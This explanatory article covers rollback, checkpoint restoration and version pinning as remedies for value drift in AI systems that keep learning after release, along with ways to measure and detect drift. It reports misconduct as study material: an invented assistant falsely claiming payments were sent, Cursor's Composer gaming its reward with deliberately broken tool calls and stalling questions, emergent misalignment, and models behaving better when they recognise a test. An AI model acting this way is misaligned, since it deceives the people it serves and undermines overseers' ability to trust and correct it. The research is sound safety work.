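# Rollback, checkpoint restoration and version pinning against AI value drift

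## What changes in an AI system after release, and what a rollback restores

In AI safety, a rollback replaces an AI system's current state with an earlier saved one. Software engineers have long done this when an update breaks a program. An AI system that keeps learning after release can get better at its work while becoming less honest, or more willing to help with harmful requests, without anyone having decided that it should. The obvious remedy is to go back to a version that passed its tests, if one still exists. Version pinning provides one by keeping a particular version fixed and available under its own name.

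In an invented example, a building firm starts using an assistant in March to write to its suppliers. The assistant keeps notes, and every week its developer retrains it on the exchanges that ended well. By June it has learned that one supplier wants orders as spreadsheets and another never answers on Fridays, and it clears the queue in half the time. It has also started telling suppliers that payments have gone out when they haven't. The retraining reinforces this, because suppliers who hear it stop writing, and an exchange that stops counts as one that ended well. When somebody at the firm notices, the developer restores the March version. The assistant now tells the truth about payments, but it has lost what it learned about the suppliers, and about forty emails with false payment dates are still in their inboxes.

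The false assurances and the useful habits came from the same three months of continual learning (learning that continues after release), so the rollback removed both. The emails were never part of the assistant, so the rollback couldn't affect them. Whether the developer could have done better depends first on where the assistant stored what it had learned.

### What a saved copy contains

A deployed assistant has several parts that can change, and its operator can save each one separately. The main part is the model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some systems add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train, store and remove without altering the model itself. Many agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) also have a memory, which is text or records that they save in one session and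 read in a later one. Other parts include the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions, and the tools through which the system acts, such as an email account or a database.

| Part | What a saved copy contains | What restoring it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A checkpoint: every weight at one moment, with skills, facts and habits mixed together | Memory, prompt and tools; anything the system has already done |
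| Adapter | The extra weights only, for use with the model they belong to | The model underneath, and the agent's memory |
| Agent memory | A memory snapshot: the notes and records at one moment | Whatever training has put into the weights; copies of the notes held by other agents |
| System prompt and tools | The instructions, the list of tools and permissions, the tools' settings | Everything learned; the contents of the outside services that the tools reach |

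Sent emails, completed payments and deleted files lie outside every row, and for agents that act on their own this is a serious limit.

Technically, restoring a whole checkpoint only requires loading a file. Writers who describe learning in weights as hard to reverse usually mean that it is hard to remove one bad lesson and keep the rest. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey from October, explains that once training has spread an experience across the weights, its influence is hard to localise, so tracing or deleting it is much harder than with a record in an external store. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) likens deleting a harmful document to fixing a reference, and removing a harmful pattern from weights to brain surgery. The building firm's developer can load the March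 or June checkpoint, but has no checkpoint that keeps everything else the model had learned by June and leaves out the lie.

Adapters are easier to undo. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from January 2026, compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can be peeled off to leave the book as it was. Written memory can be reversed even more selectively. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes how the company stores its agents' memories as files and logs which agent and session produced each one. A developer can return to an earlier version or delete a passage from the history.

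Restoring only the weights or only the notes can leave some of the drift in place. If the developer reloads the March weights but keeps the June notes, the March model will read a note such as "confirm payment to close the thread" and may well follow it. Restoring the old notes but keeping the new weights preserves whatever the weekly retraining instilled. Some systems also store activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes, instead of text. According to the October survey, such a store works only with a particular model, so one built up under the June weights may be of little use with the March weights.

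### Which changes count as value drift

A system's behaviour can change for reasons that a rollback shouldn't undo, or can't. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, offers notation that helps to distinguish these cases. It uses *z* for the system's internal state, which may include its weights, its memories and its earlier inputs and outputs. Given an input *x*, the system draws its output from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system *z* stays fixed after release, but in a learning system each exchange can change it, so the same question may get a different answer in June than in March. In these terms, a rollback restores an earlier *z*.

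Since *z* is far too large to inspect number by number, Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it in a behavioural profile. The profile contains capabilities, which are what the system can do, and propensities, which are what it tends to do: refuse certain requests, for example, or answer honestly. Another word for a stable tendency of this sort is a disposition, and dispositions serve as the measurable stand-in for a system's values. Value drift is an unapproved change in them after testing and release. (How to measure one is a problem in itself.)

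When the assistant learns that a supplier has moved to Leeds, *z* changes but the assistant's dispositions stay the same. When suppliers begin to write angrier emails and the assistant's replies become curt, the change is in *x*. Restoring an old *z* would not help, because the March version would answer the same emails in the same way. If the developer deliberately trains the assistant to stop discussing contracts, then tests and releases the new version, a disposition has changed with approval.

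These distinctions are not always clear in practice. A stored note such as "this client doesn't need the second signature" is worded as a fact but works as a rule of conduct. Deliberate updates can also have unintended side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that developed a marked tendency to mention goblins because its developer had rewarded a "nerdy" conversational style. They also cite experiments in which fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) on one specific kind of misbehaviour produced misbehaviour in much broader contexts. Approving an update doesn't mean approving its side effects, so a side effect that appears after release still counts as value drift, even if it is trivial.

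### Three routes to a change in values

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of essays by Subramani and co-authors, describes three mechanisms by which learning on the job could alter an AI system's values. The evidence for them is very uneven.

The best-supported cause of drift is uncurated data. Before release, a company chooses the situations in which it trains a model and can remove those that reward bad conduct. After release, customers determine the situations, and the working objective becomes success at the assigned job. The series compares this to employees whose pay depends on billable hours, who can grow less honest about their time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Most users who protest against a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to give in to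 protest, even though nobody has attacked it.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, retrained its coding model Composer on users' reactions. The training process originally discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to issue broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. In a subtler case, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it faced no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring. These problems are minor, but they are unwanted dispositions that came out of live use. Jackson and colleagues report correcting the training signal each time and don't mention returning to an older checkpoint.

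Reflection is the more speculative route. An agent that can think about how to reach a goal will sometimes evaluate whether a subgoal is worth reaching, and might go on to evaluate its broader aims. It could come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and wider principle, as a person might move from everyday morality to strict utilitarianism. The researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematization. An agent without memory loses such a conclusion when the session ends, but a continual learner can keep it. Subramani and co-authors acknowledge that other researchers disagree with them, since agents may reflect only on strategy, or the values from their original training may survive reflection. They offer an argument but no observed case of a deployed agent changing its aims in this way. If it did happen, a rollback would delete the conclusion but leave in place the model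 that reached it, which might reach it again.

The remaining route is for dispositions to spread between instances, the many copies of a model that run at the same time. At present, a disposition that appears in one copy mostly needs human help to reach another. The series gives the example of chatbot personas whose users posted "seed prompts" online so that others could call up the same character. With shared memory, dispositions could spread without that help. According to the series, values that involve long-term influence would have an advantage there, because an instance that holds them has a motive to pass them on.

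Such channels already exist, though so far for mundane purposes. Anthropic lets several agents share one memory store, with different permissions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, extracts patterns and draws lessons from many agents together. These lessons cover workflows, recurring mistakes and a team's preferences. If drift came from the shared store, an operator who restores one agent must also restore the store, or the agent will read the same material again.

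### Bounded and legible updates

How hard these changes are to reverse depends largely on how bounded and legible the learning mechanism's updates are. Updates are bounded if there is a limit to how far they can move the system from the checkpoint that was tested, and legible if a person can read what the system has learned. Subramani and co-authors treat both properties as matters of degree, and expect all three routes to be much more dangerous where updates are unbounded and opaque.

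A reversal can be more precise when people can read what the system has learned. If the building firm's assistant keeps its lessons in text files, someone can search for the note about payments, see when it appeared and delete it without losing the one about Fridays. If the updates are unreadable, the operator has to infer from behaviour that something went wrong, estimate when, and then replace the whole state with an older one.

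Bounds on how a system learns affect what remains when that learning is removed. Deleting the memory of an agent with fixed weights leaves exactly the model that the developer tested. After a year of weekly retraining, the tested checkpoint may still exist, but it could be so much less capable than the current system that nobody wants to restore it. The old test results are also weak evidence about the fifty versions in between.

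A mechanism can have one of these properties without the other. An adapter is opaque, but it is small and can be removed cleanly. It is also limited in how much it can change a model. Transformer compares this to using sticky notes to turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual, which would take an unwieldy number of notes. Text memory is legible, but a long file of instructions can change an AI's behaviour a great deal. The October survey adds that summarising and merging entries can overwrite earlier records, so the sentence that caused the harm may no longer exist in its original form. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent able to duplicate its own files could carry everything it has learned to another machine without anyone stealing the weights.

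Given these risks, Subramani and co-authors think companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly offer agents with unbounded and opaque updates. But they think competition from openly released models pushes companies toward such agents, as do research problems too hard for an agent that learns only through notes.

### Which deployed systems learn, as of late 2026

The large chatbots don't update their weights as people use them. Transformer explained in January that a chatbot that seems to remember its user is reading from a separate database, and that praise in a chat doesn't change the weights. Developers may collect feedback and train on it between releases, then ship the result as a new version. In October, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* still described agents as having fixed weights.

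After release, most products change through their memory and instructions. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter piece from about September 2026, describes this as the faster half of continual learning and as comparatively cheap, inspectable and reversible. It counts more than 20 startups whose core business involves some form of continual learning. Anthropic's memory feature is one example of this kind of change. Another is dreaming, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May from the company's developer conference. Developers can review each change that dreaming proposes or let it update memory automatically. In the announcement of the memory feature, the Japanese company Rakuten credits it with 97% fewer first-pass errors. This is a customer's figure published by the vendor, but it gives some idea of what an operator could lose by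 restoring an old snapshot.

Routine weight updates remain the harder step, according to Gradient Flow, because teams must first work out how to handle data quality, poisoning, regression testing and rollback. Cursor is the clearest exception. In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, the company described a cycle of about five hours for updating Composer. The cycle collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from user interactions, turns them into rewards and adjusts all the weights. The updated model is then tested for regressions and released if the results are good. An A/B test on Composer 1.5 showed modest gains, with edits staying in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages falling by 3.13%. ZenML describes a similar loop of 1.5 to 2 hours for Cursor Tab, the company's code-completion model.

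Composer falls between continual learning and ordinary releases. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions from their definition of continual learning, and each Composer checkpoint is a new version that passed testing before release. But several checkpoints a day, trained on live use, come close to continuous change. This arrangement helps with rollback because every update produces a discrete checkpoint that the company can save. However, the test that Jackson and colleagues name, CursorBench, is a coding benchmark, and a model can pass a coding benchmark while becoming less honest. It is also uncertain whether Cursor still runs this training loop. By November 2026 the company's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok, a model family that began at xAI, in its menu of models.

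## Measuring whether a model's values have shifted

To catch value drift, a developer needs to measure a model's dispositions, not just its coding skill. The two main kinds of test both compare the current model with an earlier version. In a behavioural test, the developer asks both versions the same questions and compares the answers. In an internal test, the developer gives both versions the same text and checks whether the activations have moved in a direction associated with some trait, such as dishonesty. Both tests require that someone has kept the earlier version, which is a reason to pin it, since providers sometimes change a model without changing its name.

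The building firm's developer might ask the March and June assistants what they would tell a supplier whose payment is late. One pair of answers proves little, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The developer first needs to know how much two sets of answers from an unchanged model differ.

### A questionnaire with a known margin of error

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a questionnaire with 30 questions on each of two dispositions. The self-interest questions test whether a model turns down resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needs. The oversight questions test whether it accepts that its operator may stop or modify it. Another model rewrote each question in six ways, which gives 180 prompts per disposition. A model that answers one wording selfishly will probably answer the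 others selfishly too, so the statistical analysis treats each question, rather than each paraphrase, as an independent observation. A third set contains 35 single requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

A separate language model sorts the replies into categories. On self-interest, the tested model can seek the extra resource, decline it or hedge. Only declining counts as aligned, meaning in line with the conduct developers want. The aligned rate is the share of aligned replies. Drift is the difference between two versions' aligned rates, in percentage points.

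Before comparing different models, Kaplan measured the noise by having every version answer every prompt twice. Both sets of answers came from the same weights, so any difference had to be noise. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two sets of self-interest answers typically differed by about 3 points, and the differences averaged out to 0.6. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce.

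Most of this noise comes from randomness in the tested models. When the judge scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better judge. The unmodified model's readings also varied by up to about 3 points depending on the server.

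Kaplan uses the noise to calculate the smallest drift that the questionnaire would detect in 80% of attempts at the usual 5% significance level. This is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to reach it 80% of the time). For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason step by step before answering, it is about 3 points on self-interest. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers vary more, and the smallest detectable drift rises to 6.5 to 8 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, it is roughly 8 to 11 points. The HarmBench set is much less sensitive and can miss drifts of 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions.

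A report of "no drift" means little unless it states the smallest shift the test could have detected. Kaplan estimates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, while a widely used test of misalignment has eight questions. Developers must decide separately how large a measured shift justifies reverting.

To show that the questionnaire detects drift when it exists, Kaplan also produced some deliberately. The experiment relies on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) describe the original demonstration in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it then suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Kaplan used medical advice instead. Every training set had the same 6,000 questions,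 but the share of subtly harmful answers varied from 0% to 100%.

Kaplan used a model fine-tuned only on correct advice as the baseline, because fine-tuning changes a model whatever the content. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 31 points after training on correct medical advice. A company deciding on a rollback would want to know about that change too, even though nothing harmful caused it. It should therefore mainly compare the current model with the version it released. Comparing it with a model trained on correct advice helps the company find out which data caused the damage.

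### Finding a trait inside the network

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers called activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Some traits seem to correspond to directions in this space, so the point lies further along a trait's direction when the model displays that trait.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions of this kind, in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the procedure. A researcher writes one prompt that brings out a trait, such as evil, and another that suppresses it, then has the model generate answers under each. A judge model scores the answers, and the researcher discards any that are incoherent or fail to show the intended character. The next step is to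 average the activations at one layer over the remaining answers of each kind. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

*v* = *h*⁺ − *h*⁻

where *h*⁺ is the average with the trait and *h*⁻ the average without it. To measure drift, the researcher gives the later model neutral questions and calculates how far its average activations have moved along *v*.

This assumes that the direction still represents the same trait as the model changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found some support for this. They extracted vectors for traits very early in the original training of OLMo-3, an open model, and added them to the activations of the finished assistant. The assistant then showed more of the corresponding trait, so the directions still worked after a great deal of further training.

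Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, track seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that express it and five that contradict it, and combined each instruction with 30 questions, which gives 150 activation readings per side. They take the readings at the last word fragment of the prompt, before the model has written anything, whereas a persona vector comes from activations during the answer. The direction *d* is again the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one.

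At each later checkpoint, Nghiem and colleagues run 115 neutral prompts and average the activations. If *h*₀ is the average for the starting model and *h*ₖ the average for checkpoint *k*, the drift on a trait is

Δ*s* = (*h*ₖ − *h*₀) · *d*

or the distance travelled in that trait's direction. The seven distances make up a drift profile. For each language model, they then fitted a statistical model that predicts from the profile how often a checkpoint will give misaligned answers, and flagged any checkpoint with a prediction above 6%.

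On 468 checkpoints from fine-tuning runs with new datasets, the full profile missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. A single persona vector for evil missed 8 but raised 64 false alarms. Training loss, the error measure developers already monitor, missed 102. The full profile matters because runs with similar overall drift can behave differently. Two Llama runs had moved almost equally far along the main axis of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

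The monitor seldom gave advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. Its main advantage is that it takes little compute to run at every checkpoint, so the developer can save the more compute-intensive questioning for the checkpoints it flags.

Harmless training also moves a model along these directions. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on reckless and on sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. For Llama, the sensible answers produced 72% as much drift as the reckless ones. Yet at most 0.5% of any model's answers were misaligned after sensible training, compared with 7.4 to 26.4% after reckless training. The monitor still distinguished the two fairly well, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints. Individual readings are harder to interpret. Kaplan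 ran the same published code on Qwen and found that training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading without making the model's answers any more self-interested. The additional movement from harmful content was only about half as large. A shift in a reading labelled "power-seeking" is therefore weak evidence that the model seeks power, though it is good evidence that the model has changed.

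In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) study what happens when training contradicts something a model already believes, as continual learning sometimes does. When the training data was mathematics, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong, although none of the data was harmful. They then taught a model false versions of twelve recent news facts, using two datasets for each. One came from instructions to assert the falsehood, and the other described a coherent world in which it was true. For eleven of the twelve facts, the instructed version caused more misalignment, apparently because the model still believed the truth while asserting the opposite.

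After training, persona readings rose with the wrongness of the data, most for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. But when Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used persona vectors to screen the data before training, the two datasets scored about the same. The vectors detected the falsehood but couldn't predict the damage. Most of what an assistant learns at work is probably safe in this respect, because a fact such as a supplier's new address doesn't contradict a firm earlier belief. The experiments also didn't test true updates that a model disbelieves, so it is an inference that these would have the same effect.

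Nghiem and colleagues' monitor also depends heavily on its calibration. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to a larger Qwen model, and still missed 16.4% after recalibration. It missed about 22% when training changed all the weights instead of an adapter. Even recalibration didn't make it reliable if the model was already misaligned at the start, so a company needs to set up the monitor while it still has a model it trusts.

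All these readings require access to the model's activations. The developer of the building firm's assistant could take them, but the firm could not, and neither could an outside auditor who can only send the model questions.

### When the answers and the activations disagree

Kaplan's main finding comes from applying both methods to the same fine-tuned models. The drift figures below are relative to the model trained on correct advice, and a negative number means fewer aligned answers. The internal reading is a percentage of the shift in the model trained only on harmful answers.

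| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: self-interest drift (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: self-interest drift (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Qwen: internal power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen, reasoning on: harmful medical answers | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
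| Qwen, reasoning off: harmful medical answers | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model's answers showed no detectable change until 90% of the training data was harmful. At 75%, the statistics were consistent with a drift of at most about 3 points, and a second judge using a seven-point scale saw no change. Yet the power-seeking reading had already moved 71% of the way. When Kaplan switched reasoning off without changing the weights, the same model's rate of aligned answers fell by 30 points, and its rate of harmful answers to new medical questions rose from 2% to 42%. Training had changed the model's disposition, but reasoning had kept most of that change from appearing in its answers.

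The two signals agree less precisely at the low end than they appear to in the table. The drift of 4.7 points at 25% is within the noise, and the internal reading of 20% is only slightly above it, since two training runs that differed only in their random seed were 16% apart. The pattern is clear from 50% upward. Llama, which has no reasoning phase that could hide anything, had drifted by 19 points at 75%.

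A few sentences of reasoning are enough to produce this effect. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens cut the drift of the 75% model from 21 points to 5. Kaplan also tried filling the reasoning phase with rows of dots. In that run the drift was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with the dots and 5 with the model's own reasoning, though the benefit of the dots is statistically uncertain. Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up less than 2% of replies, so the model doesn't appear to be concealing misaligned reasoning behind aligned answers.

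One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning before answering restores the influence of the model's original safety training. Some of the effect must also come from a ceiling, because reasoning brings every version close to 100% aligned and leaves little room for differences, but this can't account for 30 points. Training on examples that include reasoning would help decide between the first two explanations. The result so far comes from one 9-billion-parameter model, with only one training run for most doses, and larger models may behave differently.

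Testing with reasoning both on and off is still worthwhile, because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. Drift that had built up over months could then first become visible on the day someone changed the setting, and anyone reading the logs would be likely to blame the setting by mistake. Testing with reasoning off also gives an auditor who lacks access to the model's activations much of the information the activations would have provided.

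### Drift that the questions miss

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run with seven dispositions, in which both scores dropped sharply but the overall average showed no detectable drift. After training on harmful advice, the average fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. The self-interest score fell by about 18 points and the oversight score by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline. If the seven dispositions count equally, two drops of that size lower the average by only about 5 points, which is within that run's margin of error, and any improvement elsewhere makes the fall smaller still. Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiment because a disposition picked for its large drop is likely to show a smaller one next time. In that experiment, the self-interest score fell by 12 points, a smaller drop as expected.

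Domingues and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They tested eight open models, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets, for eight kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the results with the usual eight-question score. They express each shift as a share of the room that the model had left to get worse:

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the rate of the misbehaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60% would give 0.5. On average across the models, training on insecure code and on one set of wrong mathematics left the usual score at zero. Yet the insecure code had shifted discrimination by 0.18 and the mathematics had shifted deception by 0.31. The usual score does track the overall amount of change well, with a correlation of 0.84. It is much worse at showing what has changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores,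 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, and deception accounted for most of the largest gaps.

Separate scores can reveal a shift only in the dispositions they cover, and even the right question can miss a shift if it is asked in the wrong setting. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 25%. With that instruction, a model trained on only 20% insecure code still gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In another experiment, they mixed poisonous fish recipes with wholesome recipes for other dishes. That model behaved well when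 a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A system that learns from live use also gets a few bad lessons among many good ones, so its drift may be conditional in the same way. The building firm's assistant could pass a general honesty test and lie only in email threads about payments. To catch that, the developer would have to set the questions inside threads that look like the assistant's real work. Chat questions may not be enough for an agent either. Kaplan, whose own questions all use the chat format, cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model looked aligned in chat tests but went on misbehaving when it acted as an agent. (A saved memory needs tests of its own.)

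Internal readings have a related weakness, because activations depend on the conversation as well as the weights. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations linked to its default helpful character, and reports that some ordinary conversations push the model away from it. Readings from live traffic could therefore change because users started discussing different subjects. Using the same neutral prompts every time avoids this problem but misses drift that only certain subjects bring out.

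### Models that recognise a test

Leading models can often tell when they are being tested, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvalDetectBench*. If models behave better during tests, a questionnaire may miss drift in their behavior outside tests.

It is less clear whether models behave better when they show suspicion of being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed such suspicion, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and in one episode a model's reasoning showed suspicion of a test but the model carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting experiments. Adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed a model's rate of covert misbehaviour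 in some experiments, but had little or no effect in others on open reasoning models. Awareness of tests may also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reasoning, so searching the reasoning can miss it. Other ways of measuring the ability to recognise tests don't settle the matter, since *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that results from six of them were barely correlated.

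Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test, but the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. When Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the prompt, without any training, Qwen mentioned being tested in response to 75% of the questions, and its answers did not drift. Both results make it less likely that test recognition distorted the main findings. They provide little evidence about a model that hides its drift on purpose, which Kaplan didn't study.

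A before-and-after comparison is least reliable when one version recognises tests more often than the other. A difference between the March and June versions can still show if both behave a little better in tests, but if only the June version has learned to recognise them, its better behaviour may offset the drift. Such changes have occurred in Qwen, which mentioned being tested on 11 to 15% of questions before and after the medical training, but on 34% after training on risky financial advice. Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use and adding internal readings, but has tested neither against deliberate concealment. Nghiem and colleagues also exclude models that recognise tests from their monitor's guarantees.

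### A fixed judge and a changing model

Language models do most of the judging in these experiments, and a judge may be less capable than the model it rates. Kaplan argues that this matters less for measuring drift than for deciding whether a model is good, because if the same judge rates both versions, its biases cancel in the comparison. In the null test, two samples from one model showed no difference, whatever mistakes the judge was making. Kaplan allows for an exception when the judge cannot detect any of the change.

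The null test is weak support for this argument because it compares a model with itself. A judge can treat two samples from the same model alike and still make different mistakes about a model that has changed. Suppose a judge approves 95% of honest replies and 25% of dishonest ones. If the share of honest replies falls from 95% to 85%, the approval rate falls from 91.5% to 84.5%. The judge's constant errors shrink the drop from 10 points to 7, but it is still visible. Now suppose the later version also lies more plausibly, so the judge approves 75% of its dishonest replies. The approval rate is then 92%, and the drift looks like a slight improvement.

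Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives the general formula:

judged change = *J* × true change + *δ*

*J* is the judge's approval rate for good replies minus its approval rate for bad ones, measured on the old version. *δ* is the part that comes from changes in those rates. In the example, 0.7 × (−10) + 7.5 = +0.5. Kaplan's argument holds when *δ* is zero, but when the true change is small, *δ* can easily outweigh it.

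Li measured such errors in judges of coding and customer-service agents, where software tests or database records show whether the work succeeded. All three judges of the coding agents made mistakes that depended on which agent had done the work, and approved failed work more often when it came from a more capable agent. One customer-service judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that did not affect success. These results concern competence, and nobody seems to have run the same check on judges of honesty or self-interest. Those judges may also err, though. Li cites earlier work in which training a model on human feedback made human evaluators more likely to accept its wrong answers. The building firm's assistant learns from suppliers' reactions, so its June lies are the ones that suppliers found convincing, and a judge may accept them too.

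Rechecking the judge on an old set of labelled replies wouldn't reveal this, since none of those replies come from the new version. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) recommends having people label samples from both versions to estimate the bias or at least put a limit on it. Kaplan's reviewers checked 60 questionnaire replies across every battery and type of answer, which is too few to compare the judge's error rates between versions. A proper audit is laborious, and an automatic judge saves little of the work. In Li's coding experiments, with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

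## Deciding when the evidence justifies reverting

Daily testing will eventually produce a bad result even if the model hasn't changed. The building firm's developer therefore needs a trigger, a rule written in advance for how much evidence of drift is enough to start a rollback. A trigger that is too sensitive makes the firm discard weeks of useful learning after a few chance failures, while one that is too cautious lets the assistant keep telling suppliers about payments that were never made.

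### Why a fixed threshold fails

The simplest trigger is a daily limit on bad answers. The developer runs the questionnaire every morning and reverts the model if it exceeds the limit. If an unchanged model would exceed the limit on 1% of days, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year of daily tests is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. The developer would make three or four needless rollbacks a year on average.

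Raising the daily limit reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection latency, the time between the start of drift and its detection. Drift that adds a few bad answers every day may stay under a high limit for a long time, even though two weeks of slightly bad days are together strong evidence. The daily test misses that evidence because it doesn't include results from earlier days.

### Adding up the evidence

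In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published a test that carries the evidence forward. Its original use was in industrial quality control, to notice when a production process had slipped. Statisticians call it the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. The developer keeps a running score *S*, which starts at zero, and updates it after each day's test:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *ℓ*ₜ)

Here *ℓ*ₜ is the log-likelihood ratio for day *t*, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the day's results would be if the model had drifted than if it hadn't. The score rises when the results fit drift better and falls when they fit the unchanged model better. It can't fall below zero, so a year of good results doesn't build up a negative score that later bad results would first have to offset. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold *h*.

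A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough, gives the standard rule. Setting the threshold *h* to the natural logarithm of *γ* makes the average time to a false alarm at least *γ* tests. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 2.3 to the threshold, and the detection delay grows only in proportion to *h*. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as the permitted false alarms become rarer, no other rule can do much better than CUSUM on the worst-case average delay. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by that standard. Both proofs assume independent observations and known probability distributions before and after the change.

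*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) shows how much accumulating evidence can help in detecting, as a model writes, that it has started to make things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a CUSUM detector, which accumulates evidence across tokens, needed 11 to 13 tokens, while a detector that scored each token separately needed 31. The CUSUM figure excludes the cases that detector missed.

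The score also gives a rough date for when the drift began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes the usual estimate, which is the last time the score reset to zero before the alarm. The developer can use that date when choosing a checkpoint.

### A worked example

Suppose an unchanged assistant gives bad answers to 2% of the probes (test prompts), and the developer wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 5%. Each day the developer runs 180 probes, consisting of 30 questions in six wordings each, as in Kaplan's questionnaire. The developer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 days, which sets the threshold at ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

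A bad answer is 2.5 times as probable at a 5% rate as at a 2% rate, so each one adds ln 2.5, or 0.916, to the score. A good answer is slightly less probable (95% against 98%), so each one subtracts 0.031. Over 180 probes, a day with five or fewer bad answers lowers the score, and a day with six or more raises it. The unchanged assistant averages 3.6 bad answers a day, which keeps its score near zero. After the drift it averages 9, and the score climbs each day by about

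180 × [0.05 × ln(0.05/0.02) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.98)] ≈ 2.93

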